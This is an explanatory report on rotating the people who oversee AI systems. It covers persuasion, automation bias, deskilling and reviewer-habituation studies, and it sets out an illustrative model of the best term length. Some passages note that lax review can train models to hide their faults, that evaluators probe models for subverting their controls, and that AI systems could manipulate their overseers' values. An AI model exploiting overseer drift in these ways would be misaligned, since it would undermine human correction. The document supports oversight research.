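# Rotating the people who oversee AI systems

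## What rotation is and what it is meant to prevent

Rotation of AI overseers means replacing, on a schedule, the people who supervise an AI system. The aim is to replace each person before long exposure to the system changes how they judge it. Audit firms, government inspectorates, courts and intelligence services have long used some version of the practice, and nearly all the evidence on whether it works comes from them. Nobody appears to have published a field trial of rotation among people who oversee AI, so any claim that it would work there relies on evidence from other occupations.

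Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to draft decisions on claims, and twelve reviewers approve, correct or reject the drafts. The system's developer uses their verdicts to train the next version. Each reviewer reads about fifty drafts a day, which comes to about 55,000 over five years of 220 working days each. All twelve had settled thousands of claims unaided before they took the job. After five years, they reject far fewer drafts than they did in their first month. The system may have improved. But the reviewers may also have come to think about claims the way the system does, stopped looking closely, or forgotten how to work out a settlement from the file. The insurer cannot tell which from the rejection rate alone, and the reviewers may not know either.

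Suppose the insurer now replaces one reviewer every three months. Each person then serves three years, and the team's average tenure (how long a person has been in their current post) settles at about eighteen months. One reviewer is always in their first three months on the job.

### Who oversees AI systems

An overseer is a person who rates, reviews, approves or audits what an AI system does and has some power to correct it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar working definition of human oversight, as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks. It separates real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-written report on one patient, from systemic oversight, in which a developer watches results over many cases and retrains the system, and from compliance oversight, which enforces laws and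 contracts. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses "control" for stopping a bad action before or while it happens, and "oversight" mostly for review after the fact or higher-level governance. This distinction matters little for rotation, since both control and oversight expose a person to the system. The paper's warning about organisations that include human overseers only to meet a formal requirement matters more, because replacing the person does not help if the post leaves no room for independent judgment.

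Of all overseers, raters have the most direct influence on training. They compare or score a model's answers, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers raters prefer. The developers then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, so whatever the raters have come to like ends up in the product. Lax oversight can, in effect, make later models better at hiding their faults, whereas a lax bridge inspector misses cracks but does not make future bridges better at hiding them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the steps: a tired or detached overseer approves quickly, accepting explanations because they read well; the developer counts the approvals as successes; training then favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim; and these make the next round of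 review more superficial still. This can happen without any developer intending it, if overseers approve work that they would reject on careful review. The paper presents the loop as a possibility and does not measure it in a deployed system, but each step is plausible, and the twelve claims reviewers are exposed to all of them.

Other overseers approve the actions of an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with many steps, for instance by running commands on a computer. The human role in this kind of oversight is shrinking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of its permission prompts, but rejected 39% of the whole plans it proposed. In August 2026 the company began sending each action to an automated check by default in new sessions on its individual and team plans, though it still advises people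 to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. Where this pattern spreads, fewer human overseers will remain, and each will matter more. They will set the rules for the automated check, audit its decisions and take the cases it cannot settle, so a change in one overseer's judgment would affect far more actions than one user's careless approval.

Auditors and evaluators make up the rest, and their position has changed quickly. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access like an employee's. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced such access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, including METR. Apollo Research, another of the four, is sending six people for four months to look for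 signs that models try to subvert their own training or controls, as *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week stay to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests. Working inside the company lets these assessors see much more than an outsider could.

### What builds up, and from where

Cumulative influence is change in an overseer's judgment, trust or skill that grows with exposure to the AI system they oversee. Each of the three can change without the others. After five years, a claims reviewer might still have every technical skill and check every draft carefully, but have a narrower idea of what counts as a fair settlement because the system's drafts reflect that idea. This is a change in the reviewer's beliefs and values, which experiments have studied. A second reviewer might hold the same views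 as on the first day but trust the system enough to have stopped opening the claimant's file. A third might still open the file but have lost the skill of knowing what to look for.

Excessive trust has been studied the longest, mostly under the name automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence that it is wrong. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots had the information they needed to catch an automated system's mistake and still erred around 55% of the time. That high rate describes how people behave beside a machine that is usually right. It does not show that people err more the longer they stay in the post, which the case for rotation requires.

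People may supervise coding agents less closely as they gain experience with them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a study by Anthropic in which new users let the agent run without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users gave it more freedom. Part of that difference may be well-founded trust. People who distrusted the tool may also have given it up early, leaving a more trusting group to become experienced.

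Overseers lose skill through lack of practice. When an AI system takes over a task, the person who did it moves to checking the system's work, which requires an ability that only doing the task maintains. Mitchell and colleagues trace this point to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that the better a machine is, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Rotation addresses this only if the person moves to work that restores the skill. A claims reviewer who moves to a second AI system that also drafts claims decisions will keep losing it.

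The company that makes the system is a separate source of influence. Capture occurs when an overseer comes to serve the interests or adopt the outlook of the party they oversee, which can happen without money or bad faith. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) use the term "cognitive capture" for regulators who take on an industry's way of thinking without noticing, after long dealings with its people. They describe mandatory staff rotation as a common response among agencies but do not measure its effects.

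An embedded evaluator faces influence from both the models and the colleagues they work beside. Anthropic asks that its evaluators hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. OpenAI has rules on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, during which a person must stay away before returning to a post or joining the party they oversaw. Equity rules don't address friendship or the habit of seeing a problem as the engineers see it.

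Which move would help depends on where the influence comes from. If the insurer's developer employed the twelve reviewers and moved one to a different product, that person would stop working on the claims system but keep the same managers, office and assumptions. An evaluator who moves from one AI company to another gets new colleagues, but the two companies' models may behave similarly.

Fatigue can look like the problems that rotation is meant to prevent, but it has a different remedy. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions in which researchers had replaced one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after fifty or more prompts. They may have cared less than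 they would at work, because they were in a test environment and not working on their own projects. But the decline happened within a single session, so differences in tenure can't explain it. An insurer that saw the same pattern among its twelve reviewers should shorten their sessions or cut the number of trivial prompts before replacing any reviewers.

### The overseer as an unsafe component

Most work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, focuses on whether the machine is safe and takes the human supervisor as given. Some alignment researchers have argued that this leaves out half the system. They start from two known weaknesses of machine learning. A model that performs well on inputs like its training data can fail badly on unfamiliar ones, a problem researchers call distributional shift. It is often possible to construct an adversarial example, an input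 that looks harmless but makes the model go wrong. Human values also formed under a limited range of conditions, and there seems to be no good reason to think they hold up everywhere outside it.

On this view, a well-meaning AI system could accidentally damage the values of the people it serves. It might put them in new situations faster than their moral thinking can adjust. In trying to find out what people want most, it would in effect be searching for whatever they cannot resist, which could include very persuasive but wrong arguments. Someone could also deliberately use an AI system to shift other people's values for their own benefit. Attacking is easier than defending here, because it is simple to check whether a target has changed their mind but hard to specify what separates manipulation from useful information.

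Other researchers have doubted that the parallel is so close, because people can reason slowly and explicitly, and may notice when a quick reaction misleads them. The reply is that careful reasoning and intuition sometimes fail in the same direction, and that a safeguard good enough against human persuaders may not be good enough against a much stronger one. A harder objection is that if a person's values are the standard, it is unclear what it would mean for those values to be corrupted. For rotation, a modest practical answer is to compare the claims reviewer's verdicts with the same person's verdicts from five years earlier, or with those of an equally qualified handler who never worked with the system. A gap would show that something had changed, even if nobody could say which verdicts were better.

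The argument also applies to people who cannot be rotated. An organisation can select, train and replace the people who supervise an AI system's training, but it cannot replace the public that later uses the system, whose values are open to the same pressures. Rotation protects the supervisory role, and it protects people outside that role only to the extent that the supervisors' judgments do.

A related concern is abuse of power. Arbital's *Moral hazards in AGI development*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, says that the people directing an artificial general intelligence (a system with human-level ability or better across most tasks) might give in to the temptation to use it for themselves, and that limiting their time exposed to that temptation is a worthwhile goal. The entry does not propose rotation. Its remedy is an AI that eventually answers to no human commander,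 and it warns that appointing overseers instead would expose them to temptations too. But term limits rest on the same premise, that risk grows with time in the post.

### Hours, assignments and careers

People use the word "rotation" for moves on very different time scales. Rotation by the hour is meant to prevent fatigue by taking reviewers off a queue before their attention fails. Mitchell and colleagues list breaks, shifts and changes of task as separate measures. They use "rotations" to include moving between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same work, which also keeps skills in use. A reviewer on such a timetable can still spend fifteen years reviewing the same system.

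Rotation by assignment moves a person to a different system, team or company after months or years, so that they stay in the profession but don't become too familiar with what they oversee. The pilots at OpenAI are similar, but they fix the length of a project rather than anyone's service, so the same six people could return for the next one unless a separate rule forbids it. Rotation by career uses a term limit, which caps how long one person may serve in a post or how many cases they may handle. A cooling-off period can be added to stop people from leaving the post and immediately doing the same work for the developer.

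The EU's AI Act, as it stands in the European Commission's *Article 14*, leaves open whether to rotate the people who oversee AI systems. Providers must supply high-risk systems in a form that lets overseers understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. For certain biometric identification systems, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. The article sets no limit on how long a person may serve as an overseer.

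The rest of this section deals mainly with rotation by assignment and by career, which raise the harder questions. If an AI system's influence on its overseers grows with exposure, limiting their exposure also limits that influence, and a newcomer may notice what a predecessor had stopped seeing. But a newcomer knows the system less well and may miss faults that an experienced overseer would catch. The newcomer may also have spent years using similar AI systems at school and at work, and so already have much of the influence that rotation was supposed to remove. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which deals with the loss of human influence across whole societies, predicts that measures to limit AI influence will serve mostly as stopgaps.

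## How AI systems change the people who work with them

Rotation helps only if an AI system's influence on a person keeps growing while that person stays in the post, so it matters how fast the influence builds up. Consider the insurer that replaces one of its twelve claims reviewers every three months. If the influence built up evenly over five years, rotation would remove most of it, because the average reviewer would have served eighteen months and been influenced 30% as much as a five-year veteran. If the influence were complete after a week, rotation would make almost no difference. The insurer would have one unaffected reviewer out of twelve, for one week in every thirteen, and that person would still be learning the job.

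The insurer also has time to notice a slow effect by comparing a reviewer's later verdicts with earlier ones. If the full effect sets in within a week, the insurer has almost no unaffected verdicts to compare with, unless somebody tested the reviewer before they started.

How long the influence lasts after exposure ends also matters. If it fades within weeks, a reviewer can return after a break. If it lasts for years, the insurer needs new people, or cooling-off periods about as long as the effect. Most experiments on AI influence expose people once and measure them once or twice afterwards, so they show more about how long an effect lasts than about how it grows.

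### Moral judgments after a single conversation

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested whether a chatbot could shift people's moral judgments. They recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong, who read eight short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who does the job poorly. The participants rated each act from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked with a chatbot for five minutes, and rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the person's rating without saying so. For the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether the person preferred dogs or cats. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again, with no further conversation.

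The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. At exactly 5 it picked a direction at random. Only 26 of the people who returned had given any rating low enough for the chatbot to argue for strictness. The average ratings were:

| What the chatbot did | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
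| Argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatted about something else (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues report these shifts as Cohen's d, which divides a change by the spread of the scores. Psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect. Just after the conversation, d was 1.58 for strictness and 0.83 for leniency, and two weeks later it was 2.27 and 1.05. (The paper's abstract gives 2.07 as the highest figure.) These values make the shifts look larger than the ratings do. The lenient shift, for example, is about half a point on a nine-point scale. Sorting the acts by their first rating leaves little spread within each group, which makes d large. The abstract describes the effect as strengthening over the two weeks, but the differences between the second and third ratings were too small to distinguish from chance. Nobody spoke to the chatbot in between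 either, so the results are not evidence that influence grows with exposure.

Regression to the mean could produce much the same table without any persuasion. An unusually high rating is partly due to chance variation in mood or attention, so when the same person rates the same act again, the new rating tends to be closer to the middle. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle, so persuasion and regression to the mean would move ratings in the same direction. The flat bottom row doesn't rule out regression to the mean, because it averages high and low ratings together and their movements cancel.

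The researchers checked for regression to the mean by splitting the harmless-chat acts into those people had first rated above 5 and those they had rated below. Over the five minutes, these ratings stayed the same, while ratings of the acts the chatbot had argued about moved. The difference was clear for strictness (p = 0.008) and only just significant for leniency (p = 0.045), so regression does not explain the immediate effect.

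The two-week result is weaker. By then the high ratings in the harmless-chat group had also fallen, which the researchers attribute to regression, while the high ratings that the chatbot had argued down stayed about where the conversation had left them. The researchers take this as a sign of lasting persuasion. But if both groups ended up lower than they started, the relevant measure is how much further the persuaded group had fallen since the first rating, and the paper reports no test of that difference against the sorted comparison group. It does report that an overall persuasion score was still higher after two weeks for the acts the chatbot targeted (p = 0.043). For those acts, the score counts any move towards the middle as a success, while for the other acts it counts rises as positive and falls as negative. Regression therefore raises the score for the targeted acts and largely cancels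 out for the others.

Some of the shift may have come from spending five minutes thinking about the act, rather than from the chatbot's arguments, because people in the comparison condition talked about pets. The conversations also had less effect on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoer deserved. Those ratings moved modestly at first, and the overall difference had disappeared two weeks later. This matters for oversight because an overseer protects people by rejecting things, not merely by disapproving of them. However, the chatbot had instructions to change only the immorality ratings, so a system that targeted punishment might have changed those ratings more.

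*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a design that controls better for regression. The researchers set up two versions of GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules and one that reasoned from consequences. In the first week, 124 people judged twenty moral dilemmas alone. A week later, each person discussed every dilemma with one of the two models, assigned at random, before judging again. Two weeks after that, everyone judged the dilemmas alone again. Practice and regression should affect both groups about equally, so a difference between the groups suggests that the models caused it.

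In half of the dilemmas, doing harm would lead to a better outcome overall, and in the other half it would not. Comparing a person's answers across the two kinds lets researchers separately estimate two leanings, reluctance to break a moral rule and willingness to act for the greater good. Each model strengthened the leaning it argued from and left the other unchanged. Just after the discussions, the gap between the groups was 0.90 standard deviations on the rule-based leaning and 0.98 on the consequence-based one. Both gaps remained two weeks later, but the first had shrunk by about two-fifths, to 0.53, and the second by about a quarter, to 0.73. The fading was statistically clear only among people who had talked to the rule-based model.

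The first judgments after exposure probably overstate how much people had changed their minds, because each person judged a dilemma right after hearing the model's view of it. The later judgments, which people made alone, are better evidence.

In a second experiment, with 274 Americans, Lyu and colleagues added a group that used no AI. This time the rule-based model also weakened people's consequence-based leaning. People who developed a stronger rule-based leaning were also less supportive of new policies such as compulsory organ donation and mandatory vaccination, although the model had never discussed policy with them. The consequence-based model had no detectable indirect effect on policy views. If the same thing happens to overseers, a claims reviewer whose judgment shifts on one type of claim may start judging other types differently.

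Both experiments suggest that a good deal of influence can occur within an hour or two. Neither shows how much one more conversation, or many more, would add.

### How the effect of one conversation fades

The longest follow-up is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The study compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers, in text conversations about British policy that typically lasted fourteen minutes. Five to ten months later, 2,782 participants rated their views again. Among them, the AI systems had shifted agreement by 12.9 percentage points just after the conversation, and 1.9 points remained at the follow-up. The human persuaders' effect dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, the AI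 system's large effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

If the shift in views had faded at a constant rate over a typical interval of ten months, it would have halved roughly every three and a half months. At that rate, about 8% of it would have faded in the first two weeks, whereas the gaps that Lyu and colleagues measured shrank by 25% to 40% in that time. The two experiments measured different things, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that influence fades fastest at first and that a small part of it persists.

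Most of the effect of one conversation with an AI system would probably fade during a year-long cooling-off period, but overseers work with these systems repeatedly. The claims reviewer's next batch of drafts arrives before the effect of the last one has faded, so even a short-lived influence could build up. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly suggest that the real-world consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI systems.

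Their results also suggest that exposure could be measured by the number of claims a reviewer reads. The AI systems made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to messages of human length, written at human speed, this fell to about 12, and the system was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. Across the different groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the change in people's views very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. That second finding is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that the claims changed people's views. If the number of claims does matter, a reviewer who reads a page of justification with every draft gets much more exposure in a month than one who reads only the proposed decision, and the insurer could reduce that exposure without rotating reviewers.

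### Repeated exposure over days and weeks

An AI system can change people's judgments without arguing for anything. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot showed this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), which reports experiments with 1,401 people. In one task, people judged whether groups of faces were mostly sad or mostly happy, with a slight tendency to answer "sad". An algorithm trained on their answers exaggerated this tendency. New participants who worked alongside the algorithm then became more inclined to answer "sad", and the effect was stronger than when people worked with other people. Many of them underestimated how much the algorithm had influenced them. Raters are in a similar position, because their verdicts train the system that then shapes their next verdicts. But the sessions in these experiments were short, and a bias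 that grows during a session could stop growing the next day.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed people for longer. It had 992 people ask a language model for advice about their relationships for fifteen to twenty minutes a day, five days in a row. The study mainly tested whether personalisation mattered, so one group's model remembered earlier conversations, another's had a profile drawn from a questionnaire, and a third's knew nothing about the user. With each session, people in all three groups felt closer to the model, rated it more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice. The daily increases were small, about 0.15 points for closeness and 0.08 for willingness to take advice.

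Personalisation had little to do with this growth, since the three groups grew closer to the model at about the same rate. People with personalised models were less willing to take advice after the first session, and those in the questionnaire group then caught up. Ratings of how appropriate the model's replies were did not change in any group over the five days, which makes it less likely that people were simply giving everything higher marks as the week went on. In a test after the last session, people with personalised models accepted no more impossible suggestions from the AI than the others did. The researchers gave this test only once, so it can't show whether five days of use had made anyone less critical.

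Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the pattern that the case for rotation depends on, in which trust rises with each exposure. But the analysis fitted a straight line through the five sessions, so it doesn't show whether the rise was steady or already levelling off. The topic changed from day to day, which may have affected the ratings. There was no later follow-up, so nobody knows whether the closeness lasted.

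Over four weeks, some effects of talking to an AI model last, while others fade or grow. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for a month. They adjusted the model's internal workings to create versions ranging from cold and formal to openly friendly, and assigned people to the versions at random. People with a friendly version thought of it as more of a friend and less of a tool, by about 14 percentage points, a difference that was present after one week and then stayed the same. People at first found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week, mostly in the final week,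 when people were about to lose access. Ratings of the model's helpfulness barely changed.

After a month, people who had used a friendly version were about 5 points more inclined to think that AI systems in general are really conscious. Friendliness made no detectable difference to this belief in a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people need repeated contact to generalise from one AI system to all of them. That may be right, but the single-conversation group took its final survey a month after the conversation, so an effect could have appeared and faded. The researchers also did not randomly assign people to have one conversation or a month of them.

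Rotation cannot prevent an attitude that forms in the first week, since every replacement would form it too. It could limit a belief that needs repeated contact, but only if the term ends before the belief develops, and the insurer's three-year term is much longer than a month.

Researchers could learn more about the shape of these curves from existing data. In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) released records of 770 Italian adults who each discussed one topic with one model, once a week for four weeks. The participants filled in a questionnaire about trust before each conversation and reported afterwards how far their opinion had changed. These records can help show whether a fourth conversation still changes people's opinions as much as the first. However, only 814 of the 2,644 people who signed up finished all four conversations, so the data come from those who were willing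 to keep going. As with coding agents, the sceptics may have left early, and the insurer could lose its sceptical reviewers in the same way.

### Skill with the AI switched off

The evidence on lost skill comes from people doing their real jobs, mostly doctors who perform colonoscopies. They guide a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. Doctors who get used to the markings may look less carefully without them.

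*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. It compares 795 examinations from the three months before the system arrived with 648 unassisted examinations from the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

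A drop of this size within three months would be an example of the fast kind of effect. It would also be evidence against the simple fix of alternating assisted and unassisted days, because these doctors were already doing that and it did not protect them.

But the fall may have other causes. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the start of 2022, which freed the four centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did almost twice as many examinations in the second period as in the first. The doctors may have been busier, and the patients may have differed in ways that the researchers' statistical adjustments missed. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the 28.4% they had managed unaided a few months earlier. That gap could be chance, but it would also be expected if the patients or the workload had changed. Budzyń and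 colleagues instead suggest that earlier trials may have made AI assistance look better than it is by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in this study alone. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a later trial in Norway, found no loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three stages: before they had the AI system, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Among the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9%,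 39.5% and 36.3%. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse at the end than at the start.

The Norwegian trial can't rule out a modest loss of skill, but a fall as large as the Polish estimate lies outside its margin of error. It was also a weaker test in one respect, because the AI gave the experienced doctors no measurable help, so they may never have come to depend on it.

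The two results could both be right. The Polish doctors did their unassisted examinations while they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, an overseer could recover by working unassisted for a few months, and the insurer would have less reason to replace anyone permanently. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline after they began using AI. But the doctors may have improved with experience over those three years, which could hide a loss.

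AI may even help people who learn with it from the start. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI assistance later got better results than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so one or two unusually good trainees could account for the difference.

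### From chatbot users to professional overseers

Apart from the doctors, nearly everyone in these studies was a member of the public talking to a chatbot. Claims reviewers differ from the public in ways that could make the influence weaker or stronger. They know their subject and their job is to find mistakes, which should give them some protection. That protection may be limited, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems out-persuaded humans by 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and still by 5.4 points among people who knew more.

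The chatbots in the strongest experiments also had instructions to change people's minds or to argue from one moral view. An AI system that drafts claims decisions has no such instructions, so each draft probably has much less effect than a conversation with a persuasive chatbot. But the participants had between one and about twenty conversations, while a reviewer reads tens of thousands of drafts. These experiments cannot show whether thousands of weak exposures add up to more than a few strong ones.

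Most of the effects researchers have found so far appear within minutes or days, which is discouraging for rotation. But AI may also influence people more slowly than these experiments could detect. The longest of those on judgment and trust exposed people to AI for a month, so none of them would have detected, for example, a claims reviewer's idea of a fair settlement narrowing over two years.

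## How long an overseer should serve

The right length of service depends on how fast an overseer learns the job and how fast the AI system changes their judgment. If learning takes three months and the influence takes years, an organisation can replace overseers after they have become good at the work but before the system has changed them much. It can't do this if the influence takes only two weeks. A small model makes the comparison exact, but its numbers are invented, so it only illustrates what would follow if they were right.

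### Skill minus influence

Suppose a new overseer starts with no skill at this particular job, learns quickly at first and then more slowly. After t months, their skill is

S(1 − e^(−t/a))

Here *S* is the level that skill eventually reaches, and *a* sets how long learning takes. The overseer has 63% of their final skill after *a* months, 86% after 2*a* months and 95% after 3*a* months. *Mathematical model bridges disparate timescales of lifelong learning* (2022) shows that skill follows this curve if people learn at a rate proportional to how much they still have to learn.

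Harmful influence grows in the same way, as B(1 − e^(−t/b)), where B is the value the influence eventually takes away and b sets how long this takes. The overseer's value at any moment is their skill minus the influence. A value of 1 means a fully skilled overseer whom the system has not influenced, and 0 means an overseer who is no better than none.

An insurer that replaces its reviewers at regular intervals always has people at every stage of their terms, so the team's average value equals one person's average over a whole term. Over a term of T months, average skill is

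S[1 − (a/T)(1 − e^(−T/a))]

Average influence has the same form, with B and b in place of S and a. The value of a term is average skill minus average influence.

Let S be 1, a be 3 months, B be 0.6 and b be 12 months. A veteran whom the system has fully influenced is then worth 0.4. Over a one-year term, average skill is 0.75 and average influence is 0.22, so the term is worth 0.53. The table gives the value of other term lengths and includes a second case in which the influence takes only half a month.

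| Length of term | Slow influence (b = 12 months) | Fast influence (b = half a month) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.30 | −0.13 |
| 6 months | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| 12 months | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| 18 months | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| 24 months | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| 36 months | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| 60 months | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| No limit | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With slow influence, the best term is about seventeen months, but anything between one and two years is nearly as good. The insurer's three-year term does slightly worse. Because people change jobs anyway, the gain from a term limit is smaller than a comparison with reviewers who never leave would suggest. If reviewers usually left after five years without a limit, the best term would raise their average value by 0.07, or about 15%.

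A reviewer's value in this example peaks at 0.64 after seven or eight months. It is better to keep them past this peak, because their successor would start from nothing. They should be replaced when their current value has fallen to their average so far, since keeping them longer would lower that average.

### When a term limit does harm

If the system influences reviewers quickly, rotation does harm at every length of term. A reviewer who leaves after three months has been fully influenced for nearly all of that time and was still learning the job for much of it. Longer terms are always better, because the influence gets no worse while the reviewer's skill keeps growing. Rotation would cost the insurer its skilled reviewers, and their replacements would soon be just as influenced.

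The negative value in the table depends on subtracting influence from skill. This makes sense for a rater whose bad verdicts go into training, since that rater can do more harm than having no rater. For other overseers, it may be more realistic to assume that influence removes a share of their skill. Under that assumption, the best term in the slow case is about fifteen months. In the fast case, the value never falls below zero, but having no limit is still best.

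In the original model, a best term of finite length exists if

S/a > B/b and Bb > Sa

S/a is how fast skill grows on the first day, and B/b is how fast influence grows. If influence grows faster, a newcomer gets worse before getting better. Sa is the total work lost while a replacement learns the job. In the example it is 1 × 3, or three months' work by a fully skilled person. Bb is the total work gained by starting again with someone the system has not influenced, which is 0.6 × 12, or 7.2 months' work. Replacing a long-serving reviewer is worthwhile because 7.2 is more than 3. When b is half a month, the gain is only 0.3 months' work and the loss is still 3. Both inequalities can hold only if b is greater than a, so a term limit can help only if people learn the job faster than the system influences them.

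With the other numbers unchanged, a term limit helps only if b is more than five months. If b is six months, the best term is about nineteen months, but it is worth only 0.02 more than having no limit. If b is twenty-four months, the best term is about twenty months, and it is worth 0.26 more. Because b affects the benefit much more than the best term, an organisation needs a rough idea of how fast the influence builds up before it spends much effort choosing the exact term.

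### How long learning takes

Nobody has measured S, a, B or b for people who oversee AI systems. Some evidence from other work suggests that a could be a few months. Andrew Weiss found that newly hired production workers improved a lot in their first months but not noticeably after six months. Overseers' work is less repetitive, and speed can be a poor guide to its quality. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people who labelled attempts at social influence in text became much faster with practice, but their agreement with one another hardly changed, going from 0.319 to 0.327 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement doesn't measure accuracy either, but an insurer that looked only at its reviewers' speed could easily decide that they had finished learning when they hadn't.

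Rare faults take the longest to learn. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) shows that if all situations are equally common, the share a learner has yet to master shrinks exponentially, as in the model. If a few are common and many are rare, that share shrinks much more slowly, following a power law. A claims reviewer reads about 11,000 drafts a year. If the system makes a certain kind of mistake once in 11,000 drafts, a reviewer who serves eighteen months has a 22% chance of never seeing it, compared with 5% for one who serves three years. If learning took a year instead of three months, a term limit would be worthwhile only if the influence took more than twenty months.

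Individuals also differ from the average. *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) reports that each person's speed improves with practice along a curve closer to an exponential, and that a power law once seemed to fit because researchers averaged over individuals. The paper adds that both curves assume learning slows steadily from the start, which is sometimes clearly untrue. A reviewer might make little progress for two months and then suddenly understand how the system goes wrong.

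Overseers can get worse as well as better, even within a single sitting. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses records of people who each labelled 200 images in sequence. One person improved over the first few images, was almost perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. The researchers chose this person because the pattern was clear, so it may not be typical. The decline was probably due to a loss of attention, which a break would restore, but the case shows that a rise and then a fall in accuracy does not prove that the AI system has had a harmful influence.

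### How long the influence takes

A study of programmers comes closest to measuring b. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. Each had reviewed at least ten pull requests, which are proposed changes that a reviewer can approve or send back. The researchers divided each person's reviews, in order, into tenths. Approvals rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last, and requests for changes fell by half. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on the code.

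Approvals rose from 34.2% to 38.6% to 42.4% over the last three tenths, with no sign of levelling off. An influence that took full effect within days should have raised them early and then had no further effect. If the rise does reflect harmful influence, it is the slow kind that rotation could limit. But the tenths measure each reviewer's own progress, not months, and half the reviewers had done 17 reviews or fewer, so these figures can't give a value of b.

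The AI agents may also have improved, since all of the main ones received updates during the seven-month study. Yu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of experience from that of time, and found that experience predicted approval better, but the two are hard to tell apart because they rise together for any one reviewer. In the same projects, approvals of human-written code fell while approvals of AI code rose. This suggests that reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general, but it is also what one would expect if AI code was getting better.

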